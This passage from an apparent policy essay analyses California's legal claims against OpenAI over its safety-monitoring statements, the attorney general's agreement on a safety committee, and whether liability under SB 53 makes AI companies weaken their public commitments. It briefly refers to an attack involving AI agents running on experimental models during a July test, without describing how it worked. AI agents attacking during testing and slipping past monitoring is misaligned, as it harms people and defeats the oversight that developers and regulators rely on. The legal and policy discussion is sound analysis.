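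The agreement gives one public authority a direct interest in a company's internal safety governance. It also avoids some problems of deception law, because the attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the promise. But a committee could exist and still review models badly, and a duty to review a model is easiest to enforce before public release. The July agents were running on experimental models during a test, so the state would have to establish what the committee was supposed to review at that stage.

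Critics thought the deal was too weak even before the attack. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that in May, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit it. Their main concern was that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission for profit. Bonta has not publicly reopened the agreement, and neither of his claims against OpenAI is for breaking it. The agreement may still help him, because OpenAI would struggle to call model safety a purely internal matter after promising a state official that it would organise a committee around safety.

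### Whether liability makes companies promise less

Supporters of voluntary commitments say that public promises give regulators leverage, and California's suit is a good example. The state can challenge the truth of OpenAI's statements about monitoring without proving how much monitoring a safe laboratory needs. If OpenAI had said nothing, the state would have had to rely more on its nuisance claim, which requires a difficult argument about risk.

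The usual objection to such complaints is that companies will learn to promise less. A lawyer who reads the OpenAI complaint will probably advise clients to replace "constant" with "appropriate". The puffery defense adds to this incentive because it protects vague statements, so lawyers are most likely to approve the wording that is least informative to the public. "We take safety seriously" carries less legal risk than a commitment to test before release, even though only the commitment gives engineers something specific to do.

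There is still little evidence for this effect. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons, and its concern about competitors is plausible. SaferAI's researchers documented weakened commitments in 2025, before the law took effect, so companies have reasons to do this even without a legal threat. SB 53's penalties also seem too small to explain much. If a promise of prerelease testing helps a developer win a $5 million contract, the promise is worth making even if the company expects to pay a $1 million penalty for breaking it. A penalty that low also gives the company little reason to keep the promise.

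Companies can't avoid liability by saying less, either. SB 53 requires the largest developers to address its ten subjects, nuisance law does not depend on promises, and companies that sell shares must tell investors about serious risks. The advocacy groups' suit uses executives' warnings against their companies, which may discourage such warnings. Developers that expect to be sued for both reassuring and alarming the public may prefer to say nothing specific, which would make them harder to assess.

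Regulators can limit this damage by focusing on false statements about present facts. A company that says "we monitor every test" can avoid liability by monitoring every test or by correcting the statement, and the public benefits either way. Liability for promises about the future is more likely to discourage ambitious commitments. A developer that sincerely promises to pause under certain conditions can't know what its rivals or investors will do two years later, so its lawyers have a stronger reason to remove the promise.

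SB 53 handles future promises reasonably well by making a developer follow its framework until it publishes a change. But the developer can make the change just before the promise would apply, and has up to 30 days afterwards to publish its reasons. A mandatory notice period would make such last-minute changes harder, although it might also deter companies from making such promises.
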